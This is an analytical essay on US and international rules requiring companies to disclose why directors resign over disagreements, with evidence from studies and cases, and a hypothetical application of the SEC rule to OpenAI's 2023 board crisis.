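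Share prices fell an average of 3.1% over the three days around a conflict announcement. But over the next six months, the shares did better than the market, and the companies were more likely to replace senior managers. Dewally and Peck take this as a sign that public criticism can force a board to act. They acknowledge that the shares may have been recovering from a bad period, and that directors may have resigned because they expected the changes.

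Dewally and Peck's calculation of average returns also overstates the returns of the companies that did worst. When a company left the stock exchange, they assumed its shares matched the market from then on. Two of the seven companies that left had filed for bankruptcy, so their shareholders probably did much worse than the market. A separate analysis that accounted for these exits still found better returns after conflict announcements, but the sample was small.

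The two sets of findings are compatible. Most directors who leave without explanation could be retiring, as Dewally and Peck's comparison suggests, while a minority leave because they expect trouble. Dewally and Peck also used data from before the 2004 reform and defined a quiet exit as one without press coverage, regardless of what the company told the SEC. None of this research can identify which companies broke the rule.

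### Ways to keep a disagreement out of a filing

The simplest way to avoid reporting a disagreement is to describe it as personal. Hewlett-Packard tried this when Thomas Perkins resigned, and the SEC rejected its argument. Personal disputes are still hard to distinguish from disputes about the business at a company with a dominant chief executive, because objecting to the executive's plans can look like disliking the executive. Dewally and Peck found that when an outside director resigned over a conflict, roughly one other usually left at the same time, and they inferred that few of these conflicts were isolated personal disputes.

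A director can also leave at the end of a term without saying why. In February 2022, Meta reported that Peter Thiel, one of its earliest investors and a director since 2005, would not stand for re-election. Its press release said that Thiel, then 54, would retire from the board. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, praised him, and Meta's filing did not mention a disagreement.

News reports in 2023 gave a different account, in which Thiel had complained to Zuckerberg and the board that Meta was too focused on the metaverse, its expensive virtual-reality project, and was neglecting its main social media business. Other reports described tension over his politics, including a dispute with a fellow director. Eckstein and Granov treat this as a case of a company failing to disclose a disagreement properly.

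The public record does not prove this. If the reports are accurate, Thiel disagreed with Meta about its operations and Zuckerberg, an executive officer, knew it. But the rule also requires that the disagreement be at least part of why he left. When his departure became public, the press reported that he wanted to support candidates aligned with Donald Trump in that year's elections, which could have been his whole reason. Eckstein and Granov cite no finding by the SEC or a court that Meta broke the rule, and no statement by Thiel that he left over the metaverse.

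Terms such as "retire" can be accurate and still tell investors very little. Eckstein and Granov found that 293 companies, about 59% of their sample, used at least three of four expressions for departures: "resign", "retire", "leave" and "not stand for re-election". They suspect that companies vary their language to soften the news. But a company reporting several departures over eight years would probably need more than one of these words, because some people retire and others resign. It is more telling that companies often described a new director's experience and qualifications at length but gave a departing director only one or two sentences.

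If a director leaves without writing a letter, the public has no account in the director's own words to compare with a brief or misleading one from the company. Among the four reported cases, Mielle's and Shulman's letters explain what they objected to. At Bio-Rad, the public has only one phrase about personnel and governance, and does not know which executives the directors had in mind or what they wanted the company to do.

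The Bio-Rad filing also shows how vague a company can be even when it admits a disagreement. The SEC does not list the details that a company must give. A frontier developer might report "a disagreement regarding product strategy" when a director had objected to releasing a model before safety tests were complete. The SEC would have to learn the facts before it could object that this description was inadequate.

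Personal reasons are even harder to question. Directors who leave mid-term often cite them, and the public typically learns nothing more, according to the insurance broker Woodruff Sawyer. At Fuqi International, a jewellery company whose audit committee was trying to investigate misconduct, several filings in 2011 and 2012 attributed directors' departures to "personal reasons". Other Fuqi directors said explicitly that they were leaving because of how management had treated the investigation. Some of the personal reasons may have been genuine, but investors could not tell which.

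A company and a departing director might also agree to keep the reasons for the exit confidential, perhaps in return for a payment or a promise not to sue. This could stop the director from writing a response letter, but the company would still have to describe the disagreement. Neither Eckstein and Granov nor Dewally and Peck count such agreements, and the terms are usually private, so it is unclear how much they contribute to the low number of reports.

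Some disputes go unreported because the rule does not cover them. Dave Morton resigned as Tesla's chief accounting officer in September 2018, less than a month after he started. Elon Musk had publicly proposed taking the company private days after Morton joined. Tesla reported no disagreement with Morton, and he raised no concerns about its leadership or financial reporting, even in his exit interview. CNBC later reported that he had left because Musk and others would not listen to his concerns about the proposal.

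Eckstein and Granov present Tesla's disclosure of Morton's departure as another improper disclosure. But Morton was an officer, not a director, so Tesla had no duty to explain why he left, even if the CNBC report was right. The report alone also doesn't prove that Tesla said anything false or misleading about his departure.

Eckstein and Granov's older examples also include cases outside the rule. Charles Prince resigned as chief executive of Citigroup in 2007, as the bank's losses on risky mortgages grew, and the bank's filing did not mention the circumstances. Shareholders had been highly critical of Prince's strategy. Investors might well want to know about such criticism, but only a disagreement between a departing director and the company can trigger Item 5.02(a).

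### Why directors keep quiet

Directors who resign in protest may find it harder to get another board seat. Eckstein and Granov cite Marshall's finding that such directors lost a net 85% of their board seats over the next five years. This may overstate the penalty for speaking out, because protest is more common at troubled companies. Other research they cite found that directors also lose seats after a financial fraud at their company, especially if they bore more responsibility for preventing it.

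Quiet departures can hurt a director's reputation too. People may suspect the director of being a troublemaker or of abandoning a struggling business, according to *Busy Directors Are Detrimental*, a study of 279 directors who resigned from one board between 2004 and 2007 while serving on another. The real reason rarely comes out, so the director cannot easily disprove these suspicions. Dewally and Peck think some directors therefore criticise a company publicly to distance themselves from it. Their conflict group consisted largely of finance professionals with many years of work ahead of them, who would have had the most to lose from an accounting scandal.

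Directors who object without resigning may benefit. Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2014), in *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, examined the votes of individual directors at Chinese companies between 2004 and 2011. Directors who voted against management were later offered more board seats and were less likely to face regulatory sanctions. A board vote in China is very different from a resignation in the United States, but the finding suggests that employers do not dislike all dissent. They may value a director who argues and stays more than one who leaves and makes the argument public.

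Directors who still hold shares in the company have another reason to stay silent, because they lose money if a public protest lowers the share price. Eckstein and Granov cite a survey of 600 mid-sized companies in which shares and share options made up around 63% of directors' pay in 2023. But the direct loss may be modest. At the average fall of 3.1% that Dewally and Peck measured, a director with $1 million in shares would lose about $31,000, far less than a year's pay on the board of an S&P 500 company. Directors would usually lose more by giving up future board seats.

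Owning shares can also make a director more willing to object. Dewally and Peck found that directors who left over conflicts owned more of their company's stock than directors who left for other reasons. A director who believes that managers are damaging the company may accept a temporary fall in the share price to make them stop.

Personal loyalty is harder to measure, but there is some evidence for it from China, where companies must disclose directors' dissent. *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards* found that independent directors were more likely to dissent in the 60 days before the chair who had appointed them left the board, or after the chair had left. This suggests that they had held back partly because they felt indebted to the chair. In the United States, directors often serve together for years and come from similar professional backgrounds. A public protest exposes their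 colleagues to criticism and possibly lawsuits.

The company also has reasons to prefer a quiet departure, since a reported disagreement can lower its share price and, as Eckstein and Granov note, attract the SEC's attention. An uninformative filing may therefore suit both a director who wants to protect friends and a company that wants to avoid scrutiny, in which case nobody else involved has an obvious reason to complain.

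Directors may also fear that resigning will expose them to a lawsuit. For more than a century, US courts have said that directors may not resign if doing so would immediately leave a company "without proper care and protection". Judges applied this rule mainly in extreme cases, such as when directors left knowing that their successors planned to loot the business. In 2013, two decisions by the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes about the many companies incorporated in the state, made the rule's limits less certain.

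In *In re Puda Coal*, three independent directors discovered that the company's chairman had taken most of its assets and sold them without paying for them. They reported what he had done but did not push the company to sue for the assets, and then resigned, leaving the chairman as the only director. Shareholders sued the three. Chancellor Leo Strine refused to dismiss the case because the directors had knowingly left the company under the control of someone they believed had seriously betrayed it. He said that directors might be liable in such circumstances even if they had tried to investigate.

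The other decision, *Rich v. Chong*, concerned Fuqi, the jewellery company. Its directors had resigned one after another over about two years while the audit committee's investigation stalled. Two said they were leaving because management had mishandled the investigation, and another objected that management had hired an accounting firm without the committee's approval. Shareholders accused the directors of failing to fix the company's weak financial controls. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock allowed the case to continue and made no distinction between the directors who had protested and those who had left quietly.

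Neither judge decided that a director was liable. At this stage of a case, a Delaware court assumes that the shareholders' allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. Because the judges did not have to reach a final decision, they did not explain what a director must do before resigning. Eckstein and Granov argue that this uncertainty discourages directors from leaving in protest.

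The risk of being sued should discourage quiet departures at least as much as public ones. The directors in both cases faced claims because they had allegedly failed to protect the company, not because they had criticised it publicly. A director who left Puda Coal quietly would have abandoned it just as completely. A public explanation might help a director in court, as evidence of good faith, although it would also draw shareholders' attention to what the director had known and when. If the decisions made directors less willing to resign at all, they would reduce both departures and disagreement reports, and would not by themselves explain why so few departures mention a disagreement.

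A director who resigns over an ordinary policy dispute probably takes little legal risk. Huskins writes in *Yes, Board Members Can Resign, Except When They Can't*, an article for an insurance broker, that only in rare cases might resigning breach a director's duty or lead to an accusation that it did. If one director of an AI developer resigned because the others refused to spend two more months testing a model, the company would still have a functioning board. The legal risk would be greatest when directors had the most important information to share, for example if several suspected the chief executive of concealing dangerous test results and resigned to disclose it, leaving that person in control.

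## Rules on departing auditors and on directors in other countries

A company can avoid describing a disagreement under Item 5.02(a) by attributing the director's departure to something else. Other disclosure rules make this harder, including the SEC's own rule on departing auditors. India and Hong Kong require reasons when a director resigns, China requires companies to publish directors' dissenting votes, and the United Kingdom requires departing auditors to give their reasons in writing.

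### Departing auditors in the United States

A listed company that changes its auditor must report the change under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K. Item 304 of Regulation S-K, part of the SEC's general rules on the content of filings, sets out what the company must disclose. The deadline is four business days, with no exceptions, according to *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*, a guide by the law firm Cooley. The company must say whether it dismissed the auditor, or whether the auditor resigned or declined to stand for re-election. Cooley warns against vaguer phrases such as "parted ways".

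The company must also say whether it had any disagreements with the auditor about accounting principles, disclosure or the scope of the audit, even if it had none. SEC staff explain that the answer must cover the company's two most recent fiscal years and the time since then, up to the auditor's exit. The company must disclose a disagreement even if it didn't cause the exit. If an auditor left in November 2026 only because of its fee, a company that reports by calendar year would still have to disclose a serious accounting dispute from early 2024.

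According to the law firm Perkins Coie, a disagreement is reportable if it would have appeared in the audit report had the company not resolved it to the auditor's satisfaction. The rule therefore excludes minor arguments but covers disputes that ended because the company gave way. Companies must separately disclose certain "reportable events", such as a material weakness in their financial controls, even if nobody disagreed about them.

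The auditor then has a chance to contradict the company. By the day it files the disclosure, the company must give the auditor a copy and request a letter to the SEC stating whether the auditor agrees. According to Perkins Coie, the company must file this letter within two days of receiving it, and at most ten business days after the original report. An auditor can decline to write a letter, but SEC staff then expect the company to say so in its Form 8-K. By contrast, if a director stays silent under Item 5.02(a), the filing does not mention it.

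*Report of Changes in Independent Accountants* (Stachnik, 2003), a memorandum from the SEC's inspector general, noted that the accountancy profession's own rules then required a departing auditor to write to the SEC's chief accountant as well as to the company.

A company that falsely reports no disagreements with a departing auditor risks being publicly contradicted by that auditor, which has its own reputation to protect. Nobody knows how often companies take that risk, or how often auditors go along with the false report.

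If the same two-year look-back applied to directors, a developer whose director retired on schedule would have to report that she had opposed the release of a model 18 months earlier. But the auditor rule can ignore minor disputes because the audit report provides a test of which disputes matter. Directors do not write a comparable report, and they argue about many things in two years, so a look-back for directors would need a different threshold, such as a recorded vote against a proposal.

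### Signed reasons in India

India puts more of the burden on the director. *Exiting the Echo Chamber* (2025) recounts how, in 2009, critics faulted independent directors for failing to detect a huge accounting fraud at the technology company Satyam. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the market regulator, later said in a consultation paper reprinted by TaxGuru that concerns about independent directors' effectiveness had continued. It proposed more transparency about how they are nominated and why they resign.

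When an independent director of a listed Indian company resigns, the company must now give the stock exchange the director's detailed reasons. The director must also confirm that there are no other material reasons. This is a negative confirmation, a signed statement that a departure had no undisclosed reason or involved no disagreement. For example, Accedere (2023) attached an independent director's resignation letter to its filing and said she had confirmed there was no other material reason.

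The duty is in clause 7B of a list, reproduced in Tax Management India's *Schedule III*, of events that companies must disclose without first assessing whether they are material. The company has seven days from the resignation to make these disclosures. Cochin Minerals Rutile met that deadline after an independent director resigned in September 2024, but it later acknowledged that it had misread the rules and disclosed late, which suggests that the resignation itself had to be announced sooner.

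A negative confirmation makes concealment riskier for the director, because the director has to sign it and the signature is evidence against them if the statement is false. Unlike the SEC under Item 5.02(a), a regulator would not need to work out which executives knew about the dispute.

The rule can make a conflict public when directors want to speak about it. In January 2022, three independent directors of PTC India Financial Services, a lender to energy projects, resigned together and publicly cited failures of corporate governance as their reason.

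Many other filings are uninformative. In December 2022, India Infraspace (2022) reported that an independent director had resigned "on account of personal reason" and that there was no other material reason. Six months later, Race Eco Chain (2023) used almost exactly the same sentences and referred to Mrs Nisha Jain's letter as "his resignation letter", apparently because someone had filled in a template. Two independent directors of Remedium Lifecare (2025) left on the same day, both citing "pre-occupation" and other personal commitments.

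*Exiting the Echo Chamber* describes an independent director of R & B Denim who resigned in September 2023, a month after her appointment, citing "preoccupation" and "other commitments". Those reasons may have been true, but investors could reasonably ask what had changed in a month. At a much larger company, the food delivery business Eternal (formerly Zomato), a director left in October 2024 citing work commitments, and the company confirmed that there were no other material reasons.

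These filings show that a company can satisfy a rule requiring "detailed reasons" with a few words. A negative confirmation adds little when the stated reason is as broad as "personal reasons", which could be literally true of a director who found the board unbearable. None of the filings proves that a director hid a dispute.

### Disagreements with the board in Hong Kong

Chapter 13 of the Hong Kong stock exchange's listing rules requires a company to announce a director's resignation as soon as practicable and publish the reasons the director gave, including any information about a disagreement with the board. The company must also state whether there is anything else shareholders need to know. The same duty applies when a company removes a director, except that it must publish the reasons it gave. The rules also cover chief executives who do not sit on the board. Some Chinese AI developers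 have listed in Hong Kong and must follow these rules.

Companies often respond with a negative confirmation. In one notice, *Resignation of Director* (2025), an independent director who resigned to spend more time on other engagements confirmed that he had no disagreement with the board and that shareholders did not need to know anything else about his departure.

By 2007, Hong Kong's stock exchange had noticed that companies were attributing directors' resignations to "personal reasons" when the real reasons were not personal. Its *Guidance on disclosure when a listed issuer's director resigns* (2007), issued with the Hong Kong Institute of Directors, limits the phrase to illness, bereavement and other genuine personal difficulties. A crowded work schedule and being in police custody do not qualify. A director who cites personal reasons for leaving only one of several boards must explain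 why those reasons do not affect the other directorships.

The guidance also requires a company to challenge a director's explanation if it knows or suspects that the explanation is untrue. The company may not delay the announcement while it does this, and must publish the information it has and say that it will follow up. An American company that only suspects an explanation is untrue has no duty to ask the director about it.

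The first announcement of a director's resignation can mislead. China NT Pharma's *Change of Independent Non-Executive Directors and Changes in Composition of Board Committees* (2026) reported on 8 May that Ng Ming Kwan, the audit committee chair, had resigned to devote more time to "his personal career development". The company thanked him for his support but did not say whether he had disagreed with the board.

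Eleven days later, the company published a *Supplemental Announcement* (2026) summarising a statement it had just received from Ng. On the day he resigned, the company had also announced past transactions that raised compliance problems under the exchange's rules. Ng said he had learned of these transactions only shortly before that announcement. He said the company had asked him to approve the announcement without giving him enough documents or answering his requests for more. He believed it misrepresented what he had known, and that he could not do his job properly in these circumstances.

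The company stressed that this was only Ng's position and that it was reviewing the matter. If his account is right, the company had good reason to doubt the "career development" explanation when publishing it. Shareholders learned of the dispute because Ng chose to write. Similarly, Thomas Perkins had to press Hewlett-Packard for a fuller disclosure.

According to Mondaq, the exchange has since warned companies that they may face disciplinary action for incomplete announcements, even if every statement in them is accurate. It singled out resignations as a problem. The law firm MinterEllison notes that the exchange also reminded resigning directors to speak up if the announcement about them is inadequate.

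A Hong Kong company that changes auditors must say whether the outgoing firm has confirmed that shareholders don't need to know anything further, and if it hasn't, explain why. Yet Mondaq reports that the city's accounting regulator is concerned about companies using the stock phrase "disagreement over audit fees" to hide deeper problems. MinterEllison explains that this reason can be true but still misleading. The two sides may fail to agree on a fee because the auditor has found risky areas that need more work and the company does not want to address them.

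### Dissenting votes in China

The rules described so far apply only when someone leaves. In 2004, China's securities regulator went further by requiring listed companies to disclose how their independent directors vote, including who dissented, on what proposal and why. Its 2023 rules keep this principle by requiring independent directors to give reasons when they vote against a proposal or abstain, and requiring the company to publish the objection when it publishes the board's decision.

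Jiang and colleagues used these disclosures in the 2016 version of their study of directors' reputations. They searched the annual reports of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2004 to 2012 and found 859 proposals, at 609 board meetings, on which at least one independent director voted no or abstained. They counted abstentions as dissent because a proposal needs a majority of votes in favour to pass, so an abstention counts against it.

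Dissent was rare even though companies had to disclose it. It occurred at an estimated 0.6% of board meetings and affected about 3% of listed companies in a typical year. Around 5.9% of independent directors dissented during the whole period, most of them only once. Directors may have settled many disputes before the vote. Jiang and colleagues suggest that China's consensus-driven culture helps explain the low rate, but they also cite research from Israel, where directors disagreed with the chief executive at only about 2% of meetings.

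To find out what kind of director dissents, Jiang and colleagues compared directors who had voted on the same proposal. Comparing companies could have been misleading, because a company with vigilant directors might avoid putting bad proposals to them, which would make those directors look passive. The sample contained 2,623 individual votes on 721 proposals that at least one independent director had supported and at least one had not. This design meant that differences between companies could not explain why one director objected and another did not. However, it provides no information about boards that always agreed.

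Younger directors and those with stronger reputations were more likely to dissent. Directors in their first term were less likely to dissent than those in their second. Independent directors in China could serve only two terms at a company, so only first-term directors needed management's goodwill to be reappointed.

Dissent rarely stopped a proposal from passing, but media coverage of the company rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dissent. The share price fell by 2.6% on average, slightly less than after the conflict resignations that Dewally and Peck studied. Banks became less willing to lend to the company, and regulators took more enforcement action.

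These reactions show that a published vote can inform outsiders without anyone resigning. However, the most common subjects were investments, mergers and restructuring (30.3% of proposals) and deals with related parties (16.3%), which directly affect shareholders' money. Investors and banks might not react in the same way to an objection about a product's safety.

Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gain board seats elsewhere, but the evidence is mixed. In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?* (2018), Du, Hou and colleagues found that Chinese directors who publicly objected to major board decisions tended to lose directorships. They suggest that companies may prefer directors who are easier to control. The two studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Chinese independent directors have also had to issue joint opinions on certain decisions.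 These opinions do not show who pushed for an objection.

Directors may also dissent to protect themselves. Under Chinese law, an independent director who voted against a harmful proposal could avoid penalties for it. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* found that directors were more likely to vote against management after another director in their network had received a penalty for negligence. Disclosure of votes may therefore work best when directors risk a penalty for staying silent. But some directors record objections to protect themselves, and outsiders cannot easily tell these objections from those based on strong conviction.

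### Departing auditors and directors in the United Kingdom

Under the UK's *Companies Act 2006*, an auditor resigning from a listed company, bank or insurer must submit a statement of its reasons, or the resignation has no effect. This makes the rule hard to evade, at least in theory. An official note on the Act explains that auditors previously had to make a statement only if they thought there were relevant circumstances to report.

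The *Companies Act 2006* also makes it hard for the company to suppress the statement. The company has 14 days to send it to everyone entitled to receive its accounts, including shareholders, or to ask a court for permission not to. The court can grant permission only if the auditor is using the statement "to secure needless publicity for defamatory matter". The auditor must immediately send a copy to the audit regulator and must file another at Companies House, the public register, unless the company goes to court.

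If the auditor leaves before its term ends, the company must normally give the regulator its own account of the reasons within 28 days, or endorse the auditor's. Auditors and company officers who ignore these duties commit an offence and can be fined. An auditor who resigns can also make the directors call a general meeting to hear its explanation.

Even so, Sir Donald Brydon, who led a government-commissioned review of auditing, concluded in 2019 that the vast majority of these statements said little of substance, according to *Driving more informative auditor resignation statements* (2022) by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants in England and Wales. ICAEW's *Auditor resignations* (2026) reports that some firms still give too little detail or fail to tailor their reasons to the case, and that a growing number of statements reach the public register late or not at all.

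Members of Brydon's advisory board thought auditors kept their statements bland to avoid putting off future clients, and perhaps because they feared lawsuits. ICAEW doubts that fear of lawsuits is a cause, because auditors it spoke to did not see liability as the reason. The *Advisory Board minutes* (2019) also mention an auditor who had recently written an unusually full statement, after which the company's share price fell and directors resigned. The members thought this outcome should be expected. The example suggests that frank statements can have an effect, and why a company would fear one.

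Brydon proposed replacing the open-ended request for reasons with specific questions. A departing auditor would have to say, for example, whether a disagreement with the audit committee had caused its decision to leave, and whether the company had withheld information. Such questions are harder to answer with a stock phrase. ICAEW objected that auditors might need legal advice before answering, which would delay the disclosure.

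Brydon also wanted companies to hold a general meeting within 42 days at which the auditor would answer shareholders' questions. Another proposal would have made companies publish their audit committees' minutes after 12 to 18 months, with approved redactions (CGIUKI, *The Brydon Review*, 2019). In 2021, the government agreed that the existing law did not give shareholders or the regulator meaningful information. But in January 2026, it abandoned its audit reform bill because of the cost to large companies (ICAEW, *Government abandons Audit Reform Bill*, 2026).

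The UK standard for directors who resign is much lighter. Under the UK Corporate Governance Code, a non-executive director who resigns with unresolved concerns about the board or the company's management should give the chair a written statement to circulate to the board. The Code does not require the company to publish the statement, and a company may depart from the Code if it explains why. But a regulator or court might later obtain the statement.

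The table compares the six duties.

| Rule | Who must speak | What triggers the duty | How soon | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, auditors | The company, which must also ask the auditor for a letter | Any change of auditor | Four business days; up to ten more for the letter | Nobody knows how often a report of "no disagreements" is false |
| India, independent directors | The director, through the company | Resignation | Seven days for reasons and confirmation | Three directors exposed a dispute at a lender; other filings use stock phrases |
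| Hong Kong, directors and chief executives | The company | Resignation or removal | As soon as practicable | China NT Pharma disclosed a dispute only after the director wrote to it |
| China, independent directors | The dissenting director and the company | A vote against a proposal, or an abstention | With the board's published decision | Dissent at about 0.6% of meetings; shares fell 2.6% on average |
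| UK, auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers | The auditor | Leaving office for any reason | With the notice, if the auditor resigns | Most statements say little of substance |
| UK, non-executive directors | The director, to the chair | Resignation with unresolved concerns | On resignation | Statements stay within the board, so outsiders cannot assess them |

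## Past governance disputes at AI developers, tested against the US rule

OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023 is the best-documented governance dispute at an AI developer. OpenAI was private and had a nonprofit at its head, so no securities rule required it to say why a director had left. Since then, a law firm's review, several interviews and a lawsuit have made public much of what only insiders knew at the time. What OpenAI would have had to file under Item 5.02 if it had been a registrant can therefore be compared with what the public eventually learned. The comparison is hypothetical, because the SEC never had a reason to consider the case.

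### Five days in November 2023

The nonprofit's six-member board governed all of OpenAI's activities. Three members worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

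On Friday 17 November, the board announced that Altman would leave as chief executive and as a director. The statement (OpenAI, 2023) said a board review had concluded that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. It gave no examples. It also said that Brockman would be "stepping down as chairman" but would stay at the company. Brockman, who had not attended the board meeting, quit the same day.

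By Saturday, according to Fan and Nguyen's chronology, sources were telling reporters that the board wanted Altman and Brockman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday, Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch, replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had been interim chief executive for two days. On Monday, Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new laboratory. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. In their letter, the employees told the directors, "you did not have the competence to oversee OpenAI", and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to consider safety.

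Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under a new board of D'Angelo, former Twitter chair Bret Taylor and former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers. Brockman returned as president. Neither he nor Altman got his board seat back at first, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost theirs.

The following week, Altman and Taylor each sent staff a message about the change. Altman thanked Toner and McCauley for "investing a huge amount of effort in this process". He wrote that he bore Sutskever "zero ill will" and that Sutskever would no longer serve on the board. Neither man explained in his message why the three directors had wanted Altman removed.

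### What the public learned later

The new board produced the first official explanation. In December 2023, a committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024 but not the report (OODAloop, 2024).

According to the summary that OpenAI released, the old board's decision to remove Altman resulted from "a breakdown in trust" between them, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion and that their public statement had described their reasons accurately. But it found that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him, and that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or letting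 him respond.

The members of the committee that commissioned this review got their seats through the settlement that brought Altman back, so outsiders had reason to want the full report. That isn't evidence of bias, and Sutskever later testified, when questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence.

Toner began speaking publicly before the review was complete. In December 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reported her allegation that a company lawyer had tried to pressure her with an "intimidation" tactic. On a podcast the following May, she claimed that Altman had obstructed the board for years by "withholding information, misrepresenting things that were happening at the company" and sometimes lying outright (Fortune, 2024). She also said that the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT on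 Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. Taylor replied that he was disappointed she kept returning to the subject, and cited WilmerHale's findings.

The most detailed evidence took almost two years to emerge. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, had sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable mission, and his lawyers questioned Sutskever on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he had written a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo only to the independent directors, because his discussions had been with them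 alone, and used a disappearing email because he worried that the memo would leak. He kept it from Altman because he felt that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever's testimony also supports some of the criticism of the old board. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He also said the process that led to Altman's removal was rushed because the directors were inexperienced.

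At the trial in spring 2026, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley gave evidence critical of Altman. Murati said in recorded testimony that Altman had at times deceived her and others (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said the directors doubted whether they could trust what Altman told them (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). When Musk's lawyer listed these witnesses and asked Altman whether he agreed with them, Altman said he wasn't aware of what they had said but did not agree (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

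The nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted their advisory verdict on 18 May, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. According to The Decoder (2026), the verdict form shows that the jury answered only the questions about timing, so it did not decide whether Musk's allegations were true. Musk said he would appeal. The witnesses testified under oath and OpenAI's lawyers had a chance to challenge their statements, but no court has ruled on whether Altman misled the board.

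Accounts also still differ on whether this was a conflict about safety. WilmerHale found that it was not, and Taylor told reporters it was "simply a breakdown in trust". But some of the alleged deception concerned safety. Musk's lawyer contended at trial that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Sutskever's memo covered the same episode, but he admitted in his deposition that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Both descriptions could be accurate, since directors who think a chief executive misinforms them about safety checks may dismiss him because they no longer trust him, without objecting to any particular product.

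### Applying Item 5.02 to Altman and Brockman

Altman held two positions, and Item 5.02 treats them differently. Item 5.02(b) would have covered his dismissal as chief executive and required the company to report only that he had left and when. The same applies to Murati and Shear, who each held the job for a few days. SEC staff require a company to report even a temporary change of finance chief, both when the substitute takes over and when the original officer returns. By that logic, OpenAI would have had to file several reports about its leadership within a week, without having to explain any of the changes.

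Altman's removal from the board is harder to classify. At an ordinary Delaware corporation, generally only shareholders can remove a director, so Altman would have kept his seat and a vote on the board's next decisions. OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders, and its board removed two of its own members. If Item 5.02 applied to such a removal, the company would have had to give a reason only if the board had acted for cause.

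An accusation that a director was not candid sounds like cause for removal. If the board had said it removed Altman for cause, it would have had to describe the circumstances briefly, and it could probably have reused the sentence it published on 17 November, which WilmerHale later found accurate. The filing might then have given investors no new information. It would also have given Altman, the chief executive whom the dissenters had accused, the right to publish a response letter, which is the rule's main protection for dissenters. He could have used the letter to deny the accusation and complain that nobody had let him answer it.

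Brockman's case shows the value of a required form. The board removed him as a director, as WilmerHale's summary states, but the announcement said he was "stepping down as chairman". A reader could take that to mean that he had agreed to go or would stay on as an ordinary director. A registrant would have had to report the removal, but probably not a reason for it, since the announcement accused him of nothing. A filing would not have had to mention the memo criticising Brockman that Sutskever had sent the directors. Nor would the company have had to say why Brockman then quit as president, because he was leaving as an officer, not a director.

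### Toner and McCauley

Accounts differ on how Toner and McCauley left the board. The Mendocino Voice says McCauley resigned, while Robison calls Toner one of the board members "replaced" after the crisis. Sutskever agreed with a lawyer's statement that the board eventually "agreed to resign and restore Sam Altman". On that evidence, Toner and McCauley resigned as part of a settlement. Item 5.02(a) would apply if they resigned at least partly because of a disagreement with the company.

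OpenAI could have argued that the directors did not leave because of a disagreement with the company. The rule seems to assume that a director disagrees with a company decision and then leaves, as the six directors at Williams did. At OpenAI, the directors who wanted Altman gone had won the vote, so their decision was the company's until they accepted an agreement that reversed it. The company could have said that they left to end a crisis, as Altman's message implied when he thanked them for helping to reach a "solution that best serves the mission".

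The argument is weak because Toner and McCauley had just tried to remove the chief executive, the company was taking him back, and his supporters had demanded their resignations. It would be strange to treat this as unrelated to a disagreement about how OpenAI was run. The SEC ruled against Hewlett-Packard over a much smaller quarrel, about how the board should discipline one of its members. The rule also requires that an executive officer know of the disagreement, and every senior manager at OpenAI knew.

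Even so, one sentence saying that Toner had resigned after a disagreement over the company's leadership would arguably have been enough to comply. Fortune (2026) quotes her testimony that the directors acted on "a pattern of behavior" and that there was "no one single cause". A brief description can explain an argument about one decision, such as a merger or a release date, but not a loss of trust that built up over several years, because each incident looks minor by itself and the company does not have to list them.

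The response letter could have filled this gap. In late November 2023, Toner could have written about ChatGPT, the start-up fund and the safety processes, six months before she discussed them on the podcast. McCauley could have described the complaints senior managers had brought to the board. She could also have raised the concern from her testimony that the nonprofit was losing meaningful control of the for-profit company just as the stakes for safety were about to rise.

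It is uncertain whether they would have replied. Toner said on the podcast that she still could not share all her examples, and she had already felt pressure from a company lawyer. A letter in the SEC's public database would have exposed them to a defamation claim as much as an interview would. But the rule would have made it normal for them to reply when the public was paying close attention.

### Sutskever and D'Angelo

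Sutskever had the best evidence, but his exit is the easiest to report without giving a reason. He voted to remove Altman, then changed his mind and signed a letter supporting his return. By the time he left the board, he agreed with the company about who should run it, so OpenAI could have reported his departure in good faith under Item 5.02(b), which requires no reason. An SEC lawyer might reply that the earlier disagreement led to his losing the seat, and that the rule covers departures caused even "in part" by a disagreement. But the rule depends on why a director resigned, and Sutskever may well have resigned because he regretted the whole affair.

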